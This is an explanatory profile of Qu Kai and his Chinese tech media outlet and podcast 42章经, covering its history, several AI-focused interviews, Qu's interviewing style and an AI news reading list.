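# Qu Kai (曲凯): from venture investing to founding 42章经

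## How did Qu Kai go from venture investing to founding 42章经?

Qu Kai (曲凯) is the founder of 42章经, a Chinese publication and podcast about technology and startups. The Information, an American technology news site, lists Kai Qu among its members as the founder of "The 42", a Chinese media outlet based on WeChat. The outlet is also called "42 Chapters" in English.

A public account on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, lets a person or company send articles to subscribers. A small team could run one. In an interview published by China Media Project, the journalist Zhang Zhiqi recalls that the Beijing News ran a daily account for its weekly book supplement with an editorial team of three. An account could also grow into a business. A journalism graduate started eqingdan, which reviews consumer goods, in 2014, and five years later it had 1.5 million WeChat followers and about 30 employees, according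 to One in a Billion (2019).

For investors, publishing was a way to meet founders. In *发现属于你的商业秘密*, an essay on the Chinese technology news site 36Kr, the American investor Maples (2016) argued that the biggest breakthroughs come from pursuing insights that defy conventional wisdom. Dai Mi, a founding partner of the Chinese investment firm Joy Capital, translated the essay. Dai's work email and personal WeChat ID appeared above the text, so a founder who liked the argument could get in touch.

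It is unclear whether Qu was ever one of these investors. In an introduction to the podcast, Qu mentions taking a job and later starting a business, but names no school, employer or deal. Qu also describes days spent talking to investors and founders, which could fit a journalist or startup adviser as well as an investor.

The financial data site Zonebourse lists an education for Qu, but it probably belongs to someone else. Zonebourse's *Kai Qu* combines the founder of Beijing Sishier Zhangjing Technology ("Sishier Zhangjing" is 42章经 in Roman letters) with a principal of a Beijing law firm who finished a graduate degree in 1992. Qu remembers browsing the social networks Renren and Douban after growing up "a bit". Both sites date from the mid-2000s, when the law graduate would have been well into a career.

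Zonebourse dates the company to 2016, which is the best available date for when 42章经 became a business. The WeChat account may be older, since a writer can open one before setting up a company.

Qu comes closest to giving a motive in the same podcast introduction. As a child, Qu hated spending even a tenth of a yuan on a bag of beef jerky, but would happily spend tens of yuan or more on a meal for an interesting person. Qu's professional peers often asked one another whether they had met anyone interesting lately. Qu wrote this to explain the podcast, so it is only indirect evidence of why the publication began.

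42章经 is also the Chinese title of a Buddhist text, the *Sutra of Forty-Two Sections*. According to the traditional account in the Huntington Archive's *The Sutra of Forty-Two Sections*, two Indian missionaries selected passages from several Buddhist books and translated them for Chinese readers during the Later Han dynasty. The sutra was the first official Buddhist literature in Chinese. Qu's reason for borrowing the title is not known.

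It is just as unclear how many people read the publication early on, whether readers could join a community, and how it made money. If Qu also invested in startups or advised them on fundraising, favourable coverage of them could have benefited Qu financially, but there is no clear evidence either way. The podcast followed in July 2023.

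## What does Qu Kai do now as podcast host and organizer?

Qu hosts the 42章经 podcast on Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙), a Chinese podcast app. The show began on 29 July 2023 and was still releasing new interviews in June 2026. In its introduction, Qu promises to talk only with smart, interesting people who have original ideas and will share them candidly. Qu would be satisfied if a listener finished an episode wishing they knew the guest.

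Each episode's show notes jokingly describe the podcast as a "Human Museum", Qu as the "Tour Guide" and the guest as a numbered treasure. The notes then list the topics with their start times, in a section called the "Time Machine", followed by the credits.

Returning guests keep their numbers. Mo Jielin, who works at a family office (a firm that manages a wealthy family's money), came back in March 2025 as treasure number nine, so he was probably one of the first ten guests. His earlier episode was about the economy, AI and reasons for optimism. It is unclear who the first eight guests were.

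The guest numbers also give a rough idea of how often new guests appear. Wu Yi, a computer scientist, was number 32 in April 2025. *什么是 invoko.ai*, a page on the AI news aggregator traeai, dates the episode with number 48, the startup founder Mengqi, to 23 May 2026. That is a little over one new guest a month, down from about one and a half a month before Wu. Episodes can come out more often because some guests return. Three appeared exactly two weeks apart in March and April 2025.

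The team is small. Chen Pi and someone credited as Celia produced the spring 2025 episodes, and Chen Pi also edited them. By the Mengqi episode, Chen Pi was the only credited producer and editor.

All three spring 2025 episodes dealt with AI. Mo discussed how stock markets had changed since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model, Wu explained a method for training AI, and Wang Wenfeng, the founder of a startup called Sheet0, talked about AI agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. Qu still covers some other subjects. An interview with the economist Zhu Ning about financial bubbles, which traeai's *什么是 42章经* dates to 13 June 2026, came three weeks after Mengqi's. Too little is known about the first year to tell whether the share of episodes about AI has grown since then.

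### The conversation with Mengqi

Mengqi founded invoko.ai after working at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. The episode runs almost 69 minutes, and its English show notes appear in traeai's *An AI Founder's Vanity, Posturing, and the Peak of Ignorance*. Qu introduces Mengqi as typical of the founders investors have liked best in recent years. He says she left ByteDance, built an impressive team, told a good story about agents, raised a lot of money and then changed direction as the technology changed.

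Mengqi recalls thinking in February or March that she was crazy to be making software at all, because AI models had become so good at writing code that a software startup seemed to have little left to offer. But she also asks why so few products come out if the models are so good at coding, and her respect for software has grown as the models have improved. She seems to be arguing that writing the code was never the hardest part, and that somebody still has to work out what people want.

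She blames her company's changes of direction on three mistakes: building a "vertical" (single-industry) agent, doing too much for professional users, and choosing the wrong use for the product. The original product was an agent for influencer marketing, according to traeai's *什么是 Invocal*, which apparently misspells the company's name.

Mengqi sees two structural problems with vertical agents. The Invocal page, which seems to be machine-written, gives a rough idea of what they might be: customers want different things, rivals can easily copy the product, and the company ends up selling ordinary subscription software. If that is right, a startup could win its first few customers but have no good way to grow, because each new customer would need extra work and a competitor could offer the same thing for less.

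Mengqi says more bluntly that people build many of these agents just for investors to look at. She also says the industry has many "scam companies", though no names appear in the notes.

The conversation first spends less than two minutes on selling to businesses. Mengqi says only that it is not a worthwhile direction "to me", which is weaker than saying it cannot work. A few minutes later, she says the antics of American companies that sell to businesses have left her disillusioned with the US startup scene. One founder's bad experience is weak evidence about a whole market, and Mengqi has a stake in the argument because she now makes a consumer product.

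The discussion of vanity is also short, at just under four minutes, although it gave the episode its title. Mengqi says vanity and an attractive story can easily lead a founder to overlook what the business and its users need. She thinks the danger is greatest just after a founder raises money, when founders are closest to the "peak of ignorance". The phrase comes from a popular diagram in which people are most confident when they know a little about a subject, then fall into a "valley of despair" as they learn how much they had missed. An investment can make a founder overconfident because it feels like proof that the idea is right, when it shows only that an investor liked it.

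Mengqi makes the same point with a joke about exams. She says her last product answered the market's "proof" question, and now she wants to answer a real short-answer question. In a proof, the student already has the conclusion and only has to justify it, so her earlier company seems to have set out to confirm a story that investors already believed.

Much of the second half is about what to do instead. Mengqi thinks a consumer product only has to do one thing to be worth having. She asks whether productivity tools can also give people emotional value, and says she took a lot of inspiration from Steam, the online store for computer games. She spends about five minutes on a "crude but effective" way of researching users. She refuses to call anything "the world's first", and compares slogans like "X is dead, long live X" to the stories on Tomato Novel, a Chinese app full of formulaic web fiction.

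### How Qu interviews, and what Qu thinks

Qu is happy to look like a beginner. Introducing the Wu episode, Qu admits that many people, Qu included, don't clearly understand reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which a model tries things and gets a reward when they work. The conversation starts with what the term means. Later it turns to questions that are useful to anyone deciding whom to hire or where to invest: how an AI lab should organize its teams, whether a startup building agents needs someone who knows reinforcement learning, and why such people are so hard to find.

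Many people had been saying that the best way to make money from AI was to trade stocks, so Qu asked Mo whether everyone would really end up in the stock market. Near the end of his conversation with Mengqi, he asked whether she regretted leaving ByteDance.

None of the notes record an open disagreement between Qu and a guest. Mengqi mostly delighted Qu, who wrote that her frankness was exhilarating but also made Qu anxious for her, and joked about whether there was anyone left in the industry she cared about. The notes for Wu's episode include an invitation to follow his team's new training software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the software's score on a mathematics test. Qu chooses guests for being interesting and seems to like them, which probably helps them open up. It also means that listeners may not hear founders' claims challenged.

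Qu's opinions appear mostly in the short episode introductions. On 22 March 2025, during another trip to the United States, Qu wrote that the market was changing too fast and that many people there had started to believe in a "so-called" story of the East rising and the West declining. The wording suggests some doubt. In the episode, Qu and Mo each gave impressions of DeepSeek and of Manus, an AI agent that had just become famous. One of them called Manus the most typical Chinese-style AI product, but it is unclear from the notes who said it.

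Two weeks later Qu argued that progress from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, was slowing, and that reinforcement learning had taken over as the next source of improvement. Qu added that investors were betting most heavily on agent teams that knew how to use reinforcement learning.

Qu also took a life lesson from the conversation, writing that life is like reinforcement learning, except that nobody tells you what the reward is. Wu advises exploring as widely as you can until you find out.

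The technical claims in that episode appear to be Wu's too. One is that intelligence equals a language model's understanding multiplied by the decision-making that reinforcement learning provides, so a system that lacks one gains nothing from the other. Another is that good infrastructure matters far more to reinforcement learning than data, and data more than algorithms. Wu is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University and chief scientist of a reinforcement learning lab at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in it being seen as important.

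By May 2026 Qu's concern had shifted from which teams had the skills to build agents, the question a year earlier, to whether a small software company had anything left to build. In the introduction to the Mengqi episode, Qu wrote that AI coding models had become so strong, so quickly, that many founders were in a slump. Qu described widespread anxiety and confusion, and thought that a voice as human and hopeful as Mengqi's might be what people needed most. Qu's sympathy for her optimism doesn't necessarily mean Qu shared her views on vertical agents or selling to businesses.

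### The reading list

It is unclear whether 42章经 currently runs any events. The best example of its organizing work outside the podcast is the *AI Reading List*, a collection of 72 overseas sources of AI news and opinion that it made with the software services Tidyread, Podwise and BibiGPT. Subscribers get a free daily briefing, translated and summarized, and can change the selection.

The page is undated but probably from 2024. Its search terms include Gemma, a model that Google released in February of that year, and it describes the researcher Lilian Weng as working at OpenAI, which Weng left that November.

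These sources are advertised as ones that top investors all read. Roughly half come from venture capital firms or people who invest, and most of the rest come from business writers, podcasters and engineers. Three people at OpenAI are on the list, including its chief executive, Sam Altman. A reader who relied on the list would learn a lot about how American investors think about AI, but much less about AI research.

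Most entries have a comment in Chinese, and many of these comments are rude about famous names. 42章经 rates the venture firm Greylock's articles as average and calls the investor Fred Wilson's blog a classic that now rambles and rarely has anything good. It compares *All-In*, a popular podcast by four technology investors, to listening to big shots chat over dinner, though with an insider's view, and finds *Possible*, which the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman co-hosts, usually thin. Other sources get high praise. 42章经 says that the venture firm Sequoia seldom publishes but its quality is beyond question, and that a little-known newsletter from the European firm Heartcore recommends excellent articles.

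These comments make the list more useful because they help readers decide what to skip. They are unsigned, so they may not be Qu's own opinions. The editing is a little careless. The *Dwarkesh Podcast* appears twice, and David Sacks appears as the founder of Craft Ventures in one entry and as an investor in its funds in another.

Many of the sources also cover other subjects, so a filter picks out the posts about AI. It lets a post through if the title or preview contains one of several dozen terms, such as "GPT", "Claude" or "Machine Learning", or if an AI model classifies the post as being about AI based on the preview. The filter is broad enough to let in unrelated posts. For example, the term "CV", short for computer vision, would also match a post about writing a CV for a job.

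An AI model then writes the summaries. Its instructions for long articles open with the claim that it has been running reliably for three thousand years, to wide acclaim. For each article, the model must write one sentence on the main point, a summary of up to 500 characters and a list of the author's main opinions.
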